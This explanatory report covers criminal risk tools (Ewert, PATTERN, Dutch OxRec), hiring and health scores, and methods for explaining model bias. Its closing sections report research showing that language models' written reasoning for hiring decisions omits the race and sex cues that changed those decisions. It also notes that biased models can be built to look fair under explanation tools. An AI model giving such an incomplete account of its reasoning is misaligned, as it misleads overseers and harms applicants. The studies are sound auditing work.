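Jeffrey Ewert, a Canadian prisoner serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder, identifies as Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples. He objected to risk tools that had been tested mostly on non-Indigenous people. The Supreme Court of Canada decided his case, *Ewert v. Canada*, in June 2018.

Ewert challenged five tools that the Correctional Service of Canada, which runs the federal prisons, used to assess prisoners:

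- The Hare Psychopathy Checklist–Revised measures psychopathy, but psychologists also use it to assess the risk of reoffending.
- The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide and the Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide estimate the risk of violent reoffending.
- The Static-99 estimates the risk of sexual and violent reoffending.
- The Violence Risk Scale–Sex Offender estimates the risk of sexual reoffending and helps staff to plan treatment.

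The service had used results from some of these tools when it set Ewert's security level, considered whether to recommend parole and refused escorted absences from prison. It had known since 2000 of concerns that the tools might not be valid for Indigenous prisoners. It had studied some other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners, but had never checked these five.

At trial, the psychologist Stephen Hart testified that the tools probably worked differently for Indigenous people, but he could not say whether the difference was trivial or serious. A 2013 study suggested that the psychopathy checklist predicted reoffending among Indigenous offenders, but Hart discounted it, partly because the sample was small. The government's expert, Marnie Rice, said the tools were valid and free of cultural bias. The judge mostly preferred Hart's evidence.

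Canadian law requires the service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. The government argued that this covered only accurate record-keeping. Seven of the nine Supreme Court judges disagreed and declared that the service had broken the law. They reasoned that if the tools were valuable because they could be scientifically validated, the service had all the more reason to check them. Ewert had to prove only that the service had failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether the scores were wrong, not that they were wrong. The other two judges accepted the government's narrower reading.

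All nine judges rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. To show that the tools arbitrarily violated his rights to liberty and security, Ewert had to prove that using them on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection to the government's aims. There was no evidence of this. The court also declined to recognise a new constitutional principle that the state must obey the law. The equality claim failed because no evidence at trial showed that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk or led to harsher treatment.

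Ewert therefore won one claim because of the lack of research, and lost the others partly for the same reason. The ruling is evidence that research on the tools was neglected, but not that their scores were biased. The majority noted that an untested tool might also underestimate risk, which would endanger the public.

### PATTERN in American federal prisons

In the United States, the First Step Act of 2018 requires regular checks of the kind that Canada's prison service neglected. It ordered the federal government to introduce a risk assessment for federal prisoners and review it every year. The resulting tool, PATTERN, produces scores that help determine whether prisoners can use earned credits to leave prison early. It has separate versions for men and women, and for general and violent reoffending.

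The first reviews found discrepancies in some of the measures used to build the tool. The National Institute of Justice (2021), the Justice Department's research agency, reports that its consultants and prison staff corrected these discrepancies and created version 1.3, which has new weights, points and risk categories.

The corrections did not remove the racial differences. The National Institute of Justice reports that PATTERN predicts reoffending well within each racial group, but that the same score does not always mean the same risk across groups. Some of the general tools overpredict reoffending by Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women compared with White prisoners. Some of the tools for violent reoffending underpredict it for Black men and women and for Native American men. In the 2023 review, the institute still found overprediction for Black, Hispanic and Asian people on the general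 tools.

COMPAS erred slightly in the opposite direction in Broward County, so the direction of the error depends on the tool and the crimes it counts.

PATTERN's developers used data on federal prisoners rather than borrowing a formula from another country or prison system. The tool may still suffer from what Suresh and Guttag call aggregation bias. For example, if police arrest Black people more readily for minor offences, a long record may predict a Black prisoner's future conduct less well than a White prisoner's.

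The reviews compare PATTERN's scores with recorded reoffending, which includes new arrests, so the true errors could be larger. If Black people are more likely to be arrested for the same drug offence, the general tools overstate their actual offending by more than the reviews show. For violent crime, the arrest rates that Fogliato and colleagues found suggest the underprediction may also be larger than the reviews show. The National Institute of Justice said in its 2022 review that it was considering changing the definition of recidivism, the inputs and the model.

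### A Swedish formula in Dutch probation

Dutch probation services used a tool called OxRec for more than seven years without noticing that their software calculated it wrongly. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms", 2026), the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security concluded that OxRec had not made a correct prediction since the services adopted it in 2018. Probation officers used it about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024 when advising prosecutors and courts.

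OxRec uses 13 personal characteristics to estimate the chance that someone will reoffend within two years. Researchers at Oxford University derived its weights from data on people in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch services applied it to prisoners, people with other sentences and unconvicted suspects. The services also redefined 11 of the 13 characteristics. In the Swedish data, for example, having a job meant paid work, but the Dutch version also counted volunteering and looking after children.

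In a test on Dutch data, OxRec overestimated reoffending and ranked people less accurately than in Sweden, with an AUC of 0.68 instead of 0.75. In response, the developers lowered everyone's score in the same way. This can correct an average that is too high, but it can't change the ranking, which the weights from Swedish prisoners still determined.

The original tool also included a question about whether a person had a migration background. The Dutch services removed this question to avoid direct ethnic discrimination, but did not refit the model. They gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because that was the share of the Swedish prisoners who had one. They also treated everyone as free of severe mental illness, so people with such an illness received scores that were too low.

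The Inspectorate recommends retraining OxRec regularly, which should make it more accurate but could also increase ethnic bias. The model still uses income and a neighbourhood score, both of which the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers likely stand-ins for race or nationality. If the developers refit the model without the question about migration, those two inputs could partly replace that question, just as women's colleges stood in for sex in the example with 2,000 applicants.

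The probation services said that the neighbourhood score changed the estimated risk by only 0 to 2% on average. Such a small effect makes it harder to argue that the score is necessary. The Inspectorate did not measure whether people with a migration background received worse scores or advice.

The software errors were more basic. Programmers had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners, which made prisoners look safer and everyone else more dangerous. They had also entered the wrong weight for drug problems, 0.512 instead of 0.571. The Inspectorate simulated the combined effect of these errors and the missing questions. For general reoffending, 14.4% of cases fell into too low a risk category and 6.7% into too high a one. For violent reoffending, the figures were 4.2% and 1.7%. The simulation used every possible combination of answers, so the shares among real defendants may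 differ.

Nobody knows how many sentences these mistakes affected. Probation officers' final judgment matched OxRec's category 78% of the time, but they might often have reached the same conclusion without it. Their training encouraged them to trust the tool, and included a podcast that told them their own judgment was no more reliable than tossing a coin.

The services fixed the swapped formulas in autumn 2025 and stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. In *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the Dutch justice ministry reported plans to bring OxRec back after checking the software and investigating possible discrimination.

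The ministry saw no need to pause three other tools that probation officers use for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. One of them, the STATIC-99R, is a revised version of a tool that Ewert challenged in Canada. Its developers used mostly North American data, and the Dutch study that tested it used data from 1995 to 2002. The Inspectorate found no evidence in the services' files that anyone had tested the other two tools, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, on Dutch offenders.

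## How can an explanation show that a model relies on race, sex or a stand-in?

An explanation shows what a model's output depends on. OxRec has only 13 inputs, so the Dutch inspectors could find a wrong weight in its formula. Most of the other models are harder to inspect. A neural network that analyzes X-rays may have millions of weights, and the company behind COMPAS keeps its weights secret. In response, researchers have built accurate models that people can understand, reconstructed secret models from their scores, calculated how much each fact about a person contributed to their score, and altered images until a model's output changed.

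### A model that people can read

In the mid-1990s, an American project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Another method produced written rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

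*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains how this happened. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. The records were accurate, but they only showed how asthma patients fared with intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent them home, where their risk of death would have been much higher.

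The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The project's researchers knew how to repair that fault, for example by retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else was wrong with them. If pregnant women also received especially intensive treatment, for instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. They chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that anyone could see and change.

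Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. They used an additive model, which gives each feature its own score and adds the scores up, along with scores for a few pairs of features:

log odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + … + g(age, cancer) + …

Each f is a curve that the model learns from the data. It can have any shape, and a doctor can view it as a graph. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so a value below zero means that the feature lowers the predicted risk. The graph for asthma is below zero for patients who have asthma. A doctor who looks through the graphs can notice this without having suspected it beforehand.

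The doctor can also correct it. Suppose the baseline log odds are −2.2, a 10% risk of death, and asthma contributes −0.3. A patient who has asthma but is otherwise average has log odds of −2.5, or a risk of 7.6%. Setting the asthma term to zero restores the risk to 10%, and changing it to +0.5 raises the risk to about 15%. Neither edit affects any other term. The data can't show which value is right, because few of the asthma patients went without intensive care, so the correction depends on medical judgment. Bail records have the same gap for detained defendants.

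The additive model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The project's neural networks had scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on the same data, so the readable additive model was nearly as accurate as they were.

The graphs showed other problems. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably because these patients got earlier or more intensive care. The graph for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and the researchers found that the data contained no patients in that range. Whoever compiled the records had apparently entered zero for the 91% of patients whose heart rate was normal or unmeasured.

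Whether a pattern is a defect can depend on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, describes the unedited pneumonia model as correct for insurers, who want to know how patients fare under the usual care. It becomes dangerous when doctors use it to decide how to treat patients.

A penalty for sex or race would be as easy to see as the asthma term if the developer left that feature in the data. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) argue in *Distill-and-Compare* that removing a protected attribute spreads the bias across every feature correlated with that attribute, making the bias harder to find and correct. In the example with 2,000 applicants, an additive model trained with the sex column could capture most of the managers' prejudice in the term for sex. The company could then set that term to zero.

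This works best when a person can review every term. Caruana and colleagues also built a hospital readmission model with nearly 4,000 features, but they examined only the terms that most affected the predictions for three patients. The graphs show correlations rather than causes, so adding or removing a feature and retraining the model can change the graphs for the other features.

### Rebuilding a closed score

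Outsiders can't choose what kind of model a company sells. Tan and colleagues therefore developed a method that needs only people's scores, some of their features and what later happened to them. They train one additive model, the mimic, to predict the score and another to predict the real outcome for the same people. If the mimic adds more risk for some feature than the outcome model does, the score probably exaggerates that feature's importance.

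They first tried the method on scores whose inputs they knew. A formula for predicting whether someone stopped by New York police has a weapon gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity and one for a bulge in clothing. The mimic recovered all three weights and gave every other feature zero. Chicago's police had published 16 features alongside a score for the risk of involvement in a shooting, and said that they used only eight. In the mimic, those eight features mattered and the other eight, which included race and sex, did not. The method can therefore produce evidence either that a score depends on race or that it does not.

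Applied to ProPublica's data from Broward County, the method found that past offences had nearly the same weight in COMPAS scores as in predicting real outcomes. The same was true of age between 20 and 70, but not of race or sex. Given the other recorded features, the scores were too high for Black defendants and for women, and too low for White defendants and for men. The result for women fits ProPublica's finding that a high rating exaggerated their risk.

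The result for race and the finding that Black defendants were rearrested slightly more often than White defendants with the same rating can both occur in the same data, because Tan and colleagues compare people with similar recorded features rather than people with the same rating.

A more serious problem is that the mimic copied COMPAS poorly. Its typical error was about two points on the ten-point scale, and more complex models did no better. Tan and colleagues devised a test for missing inputs. If a score uses information that is absent from the file and helps predict reoffending, the mimic and the outcome model should tend to make large errors about the same people. The correlation between their errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the three other scores they studied. Adding 3,000 people to the mimic's training data barely improved it, so missing inputs were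 probably a bigger problem than a shortage of people. The missing inputs include defendants' answers about work and education, which could account for the apparent effect of race.

### What COMPAS does with age

*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* tries to isolate the effect of age instead of reproducing the whole score. The company's handbook gives a formula for the violent score that multiplies age by a fixed weight. A defendant's raw score, before the software converts it to a number from 1 to 10, should therefore fall in a straight line as age rises.

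Rudin, Wang and Coker checked this with people whose other answers should add nothing to their scores. Someone arrested for the first time has no criminal record, and their age at first arrest equals their current age. If their remaining answers are also the least risky, they should have the lowest possible raw score for their age. On a graph of raw score against age, these people would form the lower edge, and the handbook's formula implies that this edge is straight.

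The edge was curved. The general score fell by 0.056 a year up to about age 33, by 0.033 a year from then until about 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. The violent score fell by 0.205 a year up to about age 22, roughly eight times as fast as after 48.

Age and race are correlated in the Broward data. ProPublica had adjusted for age by sorting defendants into three broad bands. If one band included both 26-year-olds and 44-year-olds, the analysis would make no distinction between them, although their raw scores differ by 0.78 on the curve. If Black defendants in a band are younger on average than the others in it, part of the effect of their age may appear as an effect of race.

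The researchers then subtracted the age curve and tried to predict the rest of the score, with and without race as an input. Adding race reduced the typical error by about 3% at most. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race beyond age and criminal history. Missing answers linked to race would usually make race look more important in such a test, so the small effect supports their conclusion.

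But a small improvement in prediction can still mean a noticeable difference between groups. In one of their models, adding race reduced the error in the general score from 0.573 to 0.562. If the two groups were equally large and race were unrelated to the other inputs, the implied gap in average raw score would be

2 × √(0.573² − 0.562²) ≈ 0.22

That is as much as four years of age for a young defendant. The real groups don't meet these conditions exactly, so this only roughly indicates how large a "weak" dependence could be.

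The search also found possible errors in individual records. One defendant with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, had a violent score of 1, the lowest possible. Outsiders can't tell whether someone entered the wrong data or the formula produces this score from correct data. The violent score uses up to 26 answers, so if 1% of answers were wrong, nearly a quarter of defendants would have at least one error in theirs.

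### The company's objections

Two Northpointe researchers, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, published a response. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes its main objections and answers them.

Northpointe said the researchers had mistaken a "clearly informal description" in a practitioners' guide for the full technical formula. It added that discussing how the score transforms its variables was beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues replied that the guide prints an equation, and that practitioners or reporters could easily make the same mistake. Northpointe's answer supports the reconstruction on the central fact, since it suggests that COMPAS may well transform age before weighting it.

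A more serious objection was that the researchers had counted criminal charges, whereas COMPAS counts arrests. When they repeated the analysis with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relationship between criminal history and the general score. Their original claim that the score depends only weakly on criminal history is therefore less secure than their finding about age.

Northpointe also pointed out that agencies using COMPAS already have full access to its variables and scoring process. Defendants do not have that access. In Wisconsin, presentence reports must warn courts that the company has kept the weighting secret.

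### Dividing a score among its features

A job applicant may care less about the whole model than about what lowered their own score. One way to explain that score is with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a prize among players who won it together. Lundberg and Lee adapted the method to predictive models in 2017 under the name SHAP. To use it, a researcher needs the person's features, a comparison group and a model they can run many times. The method gives each feature a number, and these numbers add up to the difference between the person's score and the comparison group's average score.

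The method reveals the person's features one at a time and records how the expected score changes. The change can depend on the order, so the method averages it over every possible order. Suppose a score drops by 1 only if a résumé contains both "women's" and "chess", and the comparison résumés contain neither. Whichever word is revealed first changes nothing, and the other lowers the score by 1. Each word comes second in half of the orders, so each has an average change, or Shapley value, of −0.5.

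Let M be the number of features, S a set of features that doesn't include feature i, |S| the number of features in S, and v(S) the expected score when only the features in S are known. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every such set S. The last bracket is the change from revealing feature i after the features in S. The fraction before it is the share of all orders in which exactly those features come before i.

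For a linear model, the formula becomes much simpler. Suppose a résumé scorer adds up weighted terms, and the term "women's club" has a weight of −1 and appears in 10% of résumés. Before revealing whether a particular résumé has the term, the method expects it to contribute −1 × 0.1, or −0.1. If the résumé does have it, the contribution becomes −1. The change is −0.9. If the method treats the features as independent, this change is the same in every order, so it is also the average:

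φ = weight × (value − average value) = −1 × (1 − 0.1) = −0.9

A résumé without the term gets −1 × (0 − 0.1), or +0.1. In a pool of 100, the ten values of −0.9 and the ninety values of +0.1 average zero, as does each curve in the pneumonia model.

The −0.9 shows that this scorer lowers the résumé's score for containing the term. Deleting only the term would raise the score by a full point, not 0.9, because the −0.9 is relative to the average résumé rather than to the same résumé without the term. If Amazon's models were linear, a calculation like this would have exposed their penalty for "women's".

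A negative weight on one term doesn't prove that women score lower than men overall, because other terms may favour them. It also doesn't show whether the cause is recruiters' prejudice or something else in the training data. Nor does it show that the applicant lost an interview, since a strong résumé might pass the cut-off anyway.

The number also depends on the comparison group. Compared with applicants from a college where half the students list a women's club, the same term would contribute −0.5. If all the students listed one, the term would contribute nothing, although its weight would still be −1.

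Averages can also make a rare penalty look unimportant. Ignoring plus and minus signs, the women's club term contributes an average of 0.18 per résumé, while a programming language with a weight of 0.4 that appears in half of résumés contributes 0.2. An auditor who ranked terms by average contribution would put the programming language first, even though the women's club term changes a résumé's score by two and a half times as much.

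Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2020), in *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*, used Shapley values to look for racial bias in COMPAS. Because they couldn't run COMPAS, they trained a model on ProPublica's data to predict which defendants it rated low risk. Race's average contribution to the predictions, ignoring sign, was 0.05. Being White made a low rating more likely and being Black made it less likely. When they randomly shuffled race among the defendants and recalculated, the average fell to 0.01, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the original result.

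But these Shapley values describe the mimic, which received race as an input, unlike COMPAS. Like the mimic built by Tan and colleagues, this one also lacked the questionnaire answers. A Shapley value proves that a model relies on a feature only when it is calculated from that model.

### Images that change a diagnosis

Dividing a score among features works less well for photographs, because a single pixel means little to a doctor. The usual explanation for an image model is a saliency map, which highlights the regions that most influenced the output. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) argues that such maps suit skin images poorly. A map can highlight a mole without showing whether its colour or its pattern mattered, and some important features are spread across the whole picture.

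They instead used counterfactual images, which are copies of a photograph altered in ways that change the classifier's answer. This resembles the paired résumé audit, except that an auditor must decide in advance to change the name. Here a second model, an image generator, searches for changes to the photograph that affect the classifier's answer.

The team examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless growths that look like it. The classifiers included DeepDerm, an earlier version of ModelDerm and two smartphone apps. For each classifier, the team trained one generator on ordinary photographs and another on images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifier for examining skin. Each generator learned to turn a picture into two realistic versions, one that the classifier would classify as benign and one as malignant. The team also trained the generators to avoid changes that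 did not affect the classifier's output.

Dermatologists removed image pairs with visible flaws. Two of them independently examined the remaining pairs without knowing which version the classifier had labeled malignant. They noted which image looked more like melanoma and listed the visible differences. Across thousands of images, these notes showed which features raised or lowered each classifier's output.

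The dermatologists most often noticed a difference in how dark the growth was. Darker growths generally pushed the classifiers towards melanoma, as they would a dermatologist. But they pushed ModelDerm away from melanoma on images taken through a dermatoscope, which were absent from its training data. The classifiers also relied on potentially undesirable features, including the texture of the surrounding skin and the picture's colour balance. Skin texture may carry some medical information, because sun damage raises the risk of skin cancer. Colour balance depends partly on the camera and lighting, so a classifier that relies on it may have learned a coincidence in how people collected the training photographs.

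This evidence is stronger than evidence from a mimic because the researchers tested the classifiers' responses directly. They used the original weights for four of the five classifiers and trained a close copy of a competition winner for the fifth. But the method can reveal only features that the generator can produce and the doctors can see. The number of times a feature appears in the doctors' notes is only a rough guide to its importance, because it also depends on how common the feature is in the photographs.

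Researchers have begun to use similar methods to study how models recognise race. Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* describes a generator applied to several kinds of classifier, including one that predicts race from chest X-rays. A method called DREAM, described in an abstract on a Stanford University publications page, looks for the signals that let image models predict a demographic attribute. The signals it identified account for about 42% of the models' performance on skin images but only about 15% in radiology, which leaves most of the radiology models' performance unexplained.

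### A fault in the system or an inequality in society

Finding that a model relies on sex or a stand-in doesn't settle what to do about it. *From Explaining to Diagnosing* (Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, 2025) distinguishes cases where an injustice distorts the data, so that the system misrepresents people, from cases where the data accurately describe an unjust society. It associates the first kind with what the philosopher Nancy Fraser calls recognition, or respect for people's identities, and the second with redistribution, or a fairer division of resources.

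They illustrate the difference with two invented rejection letters, each based on the three features with the largest Shapley values. In one, a technology company tells an applicant that she has under three years' experience in the industry, went to an all-female college and doesn't know the programming language Java. The college is an obvious stand-in for sex, and treating it as a weakness misrepresents her ability. The company should repair the system, and the applicant might use the letter to support a discrimination claim.

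In the other letter, a bank refuses a loan and cites the age of the customer's oldest account, the number of credit cards they own and the lack of a property loan. The lack of a property loan can also stand in for sex, because past discrimination left women with less property. But Fahimi and colleagues assume that it accurately predicts repayment and that using it is legal. Correcting the bank's data would not change who owns property, so they call for wider social and political change. The bank could also decide not to use the system.

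The distinction is useful, but an explanation alone can't show which case applies. Both letters list features that lowered a score. Deciding between the cases requires outside evidence about whether graduates of women's colleges do the job as well as others, or whether customers without property loans repay less often. Fahimi and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is hard to make. A shortage of women in a hiring data set could be a distortion of the data or an accurate record of an unequal industry.

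Their fix for the hiring system is also too simple. They propose balancing the data, for example by adding artificial résumés from women, but this would not correct prejudiced labels, just as it would not in Suresh and Guttag's hypothetical hiring model.

The same accurate prediction can lead to different decisions. Fahimi and colleagues discuss an algorithm designed for Austria's public employment service, which estimated people's chances of finding work and lowered the estimate for being female and for having care responsibilities. The service planned to support only people with chances between 25% and 66%. The lower estimates for women could be accurate, since women do face worse odds in the labour market. But the service could have used the same estimates to direct more help to women instead of excluding those with the lowest chances.

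The COMPAS questionnaire asks how hard it is for the defendant to find a job that pays above the minimum wage. If an explanation showed that this answer raised many Black defendants' scores, it couldn't show whether people who struggle to find work commit more crimes or whether police only arrest them more often. Better access to jobs might reduce the risk in the first case, while the second requires a label that measures crime better than arrests do.

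## When do explanations miss the bias?

An explanation of a model's inputs can be accurate and still miss a bias that comes from the label. It can also miss a cue that nobody thought to look for, and a language model's written reasoning can leave out whatever changed its answer. Even when an explanation exposes a bias, people who see it may still follow the model.

### A wrong label leaves no trace in the inputs

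Explanations can miss bias that comes from the label a model is trained to predict. The health-care algorithm that passed over sick Black patients was trained to predict the next year's spending. The trained model is a formula that turns a patient's features into a number, and an explanation tool examines only that formula and those features. If a hospital renamed the output from "expected cost" to "health risk", every figure in the explanation would stay the same.

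Suppose White patients see a specialist four times a year and Black patients with the same illnesses see one once. A model that never receives race learns this formula:

predicted cost = $600 + $1,800 × conditions + $600 × specialist visits

The table uses Shapley values to explain two patients' scores. The comparison is with an average patient who has three conditions and 2.5 visits.

| | White patient: 3 conditions, 4 visits | Black patient: 4 conditions, 1 visit |
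|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| Contribution of conditions | $0 | +$1,800 |
| Contribution of visits | +$900 | −$900 |
| Predicted cost | $8,400 | $8,400 |

A doctor could reasonably approve both explanations, because illness raises the score and people who often see specialists do tend to be sicker. But the score is faulty because it doesn't rank the sicker patient higher. To notice this, the doctor has to know that the score is supposed to measure illness, and then compare it with how ill the patients are.

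An auditor who knew the patients' race could find that specialist visits raise White patients' scores and lower Black patients' scores. But the numbers would look the same if Black patients really needed fewer specialists. Comparing the score with a model of the real outcome, as Tan and colleagues did for COMPAS, doesn't help either if that outcome is still cost. Both models would give visits the same weight, so the comparison wouldn't reveal the bias.

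The comparison works only with a better outcome measure. If the auditor trained a second model to predict illness, and visits didn't improve the prediction once the number of conditions was known, that model would give visits no weight. The $600 would then stand out. Obermeyer and colleagues could make this kind of check because they had diagnoses and blood tests. Auditors of recidivism scores usually have no better measure than arrests, so even a complete explanation leaves open whether the scores are biased.

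### Cues that nobody is looking for

A bad input should be easier to catch than a bad label because people can often recognise it once they see it, but seeing it is difficult. For example, Badgeley and colleagues found in 2019 that a model for detecting hip fractures relied on the type of scanner, which no doctor would defend as a sign of a fracture.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted spurious cues in training images to test whether explanations would reveal them. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital's text tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. For example, they put the tag on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They then checked that the network had learned to rely on the cue.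 A network counted as faulty if adding the cue to an image from another class changed its prediction more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10% of the time.

They tried three types of explanation:

- Feature attribution produces a saliency map of each image.
- Concept activation measures how much the answer depends on a concept that the user has chosen to test.
- Training point ranking lists the training images that most influenced the answer.

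One study of attribution methods scored how closely one highlighted map resembled another. Scores of 0.2 to 0.4 meant weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and over 0.75 high. When a tagged hand X-ray went into a faulty network that relied on the tag, the maps from four methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. These maps can therefore support the suspicions of someone who already suspects the tag. But maps from sound networks, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the same ideal map, so a highlighted tag doesn't prove that a network uses it.

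Someone who doesn't know about the tag might look only at images without it. On those images, maps from faulty and sound networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for the fourth. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert anyone to the fault, and a hospital with one network has no sound copy to compare it with. But the maps did differ, since 0.35 is weak similarity on their scale. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also argues that some explanations may be able to detect unknown cues.

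Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it gave fewer false alarms. When they tested only medical concepts, they could not tell the faulty networks from the sound ones. Neither attribution nor concept activation detected the blur, even when the researchers knew it was there.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they would be to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some participants received a warning about possible false cues. The table gives the median answers.

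| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Feature attribution | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and concept activation rejected the faulty model. Unwarned participants who saw an explanation only became more hesitant, rating the faulty model 3 instead of 4. With training point ranking, participants were just as hesitant about the sound model.

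The blur result is the most worrying for medicine, because the cue that lets networks recognise race in X-rays also seems to be invisible to radiologists. All of these tests assume an honest developer, but other researchers have shown that a developer can build a biased model that looks fair when examined with an explanation tool.

### Reasoning that never mentions race or sex

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found a large bias in language models' hiring decisions that an employer would have missed if they had looked for prejudice in the models' written reasons for each rejection.

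The experiment used real résumés from information technology workers, changing only the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Each model had to decide whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt also included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a reminder of the law to a long statement of fair hiring principles, and the results are averaged over all four.

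In this simple setting the instructions appeared to work, with gaps by race of no more than about 2 percentage points in the four open models. Then the researchers added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, locations and the description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no".

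Asking the commercial models to reason first removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Across the study, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Meta's page includes language about diversity, which might have explained the direction of the gaps, but they were about as large after the researchers deleted it.

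The researchers then searched the models' reasoning for references to race or sex, using keywords and a review by GPT-4o, and found none. They looked most closely at Claude Sonnet 4, which invited Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often in one setting. For 63 résumés, its decision changed when the name and pronouns changed, but neither appeared as a factor in its reasoning.

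In one of these pairs, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker" on the same résumé. In both answers, it noted about 20 years of experience, a military background and an untidy résumé. It called Williams's skills "transferable" and treated the format as a minor issue, but took the same background and format as reasons to doubt that Baker belonged in the top tier. Either answer would look reasonable to a recruiter who saw only one of them.

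Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, followed up by testing seven models on the same collection of résumés. They had a language model suggest features that might affect decisions, then made paired versions of each application, one with more of a given feature and one with less. They counted a bias as unstated if the feature changed decisions significantly and the model cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision flipped.

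Five of the seven models had an unstated preference for women, and five had one for candidates who appeared to be Black, with effects of roughly 3 to 5 points. The method also found that QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers for a job that didn't call for Spanish, a preference nobody had set out to test.

But models do sometimes mention race or sex. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. However, a model can mention a feature without disclosing its effect. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant, and only a paired test can show whether it affected the decision.

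### Finding race and sex inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also looked for the bias in the models' internal states. As a language model reads, each layer represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can treat each list as a point in space, where a concept often corresponds to a direction.

To find the direction for race, the researchers ran a model on invented scenarios that signalled that a person was either Black or White, and averaged the activations for each group. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each number by its usual spread and scaled the result to length 1. They found the direction for sex in the same way.

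Let u be one of these directions, and let r₁ and r₂ be the two groups' average activations. The neutral point b is halfway between the groups along u:

b = ½(r₁·u + r₂·u)

The dot product r₁·u measures how far r₁ lies along the direction u. While the model reads a résumé, the edit replaces each activation v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

If men average 3 along the direction for sex and women average 1, then b is 2. Activations at 2.8 and 1.1 both move to 2, while their components at right angles to that direction stay the same. The researchers subtracted one such term for race and another for sex, in every layer and for every text.

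In the four open models, this cut the gaps to less than 1 point usually and less than 2.5 points always. The loss in general ability varied by model. The table gives scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

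The edit also changed how many people the models accepted. In the simple setting the overall rate moved by at most 1.8 points, but in the realistic one Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate rose 13.5 points, from 53.5% to 67%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. That probably explains only part of this rise, because a 12-point gap between two groups puts each of them only 6 points from the average. The edit also seems to have made this model more likely to accept candidates in general.

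The paired résumés show that names and pronouns changed the models' decisions, since nothing else differed. When the researchers removed the information along the directions for race and sex, the gaps almost vanished, which is evidence that names and pronouns affected the decisions through that information.

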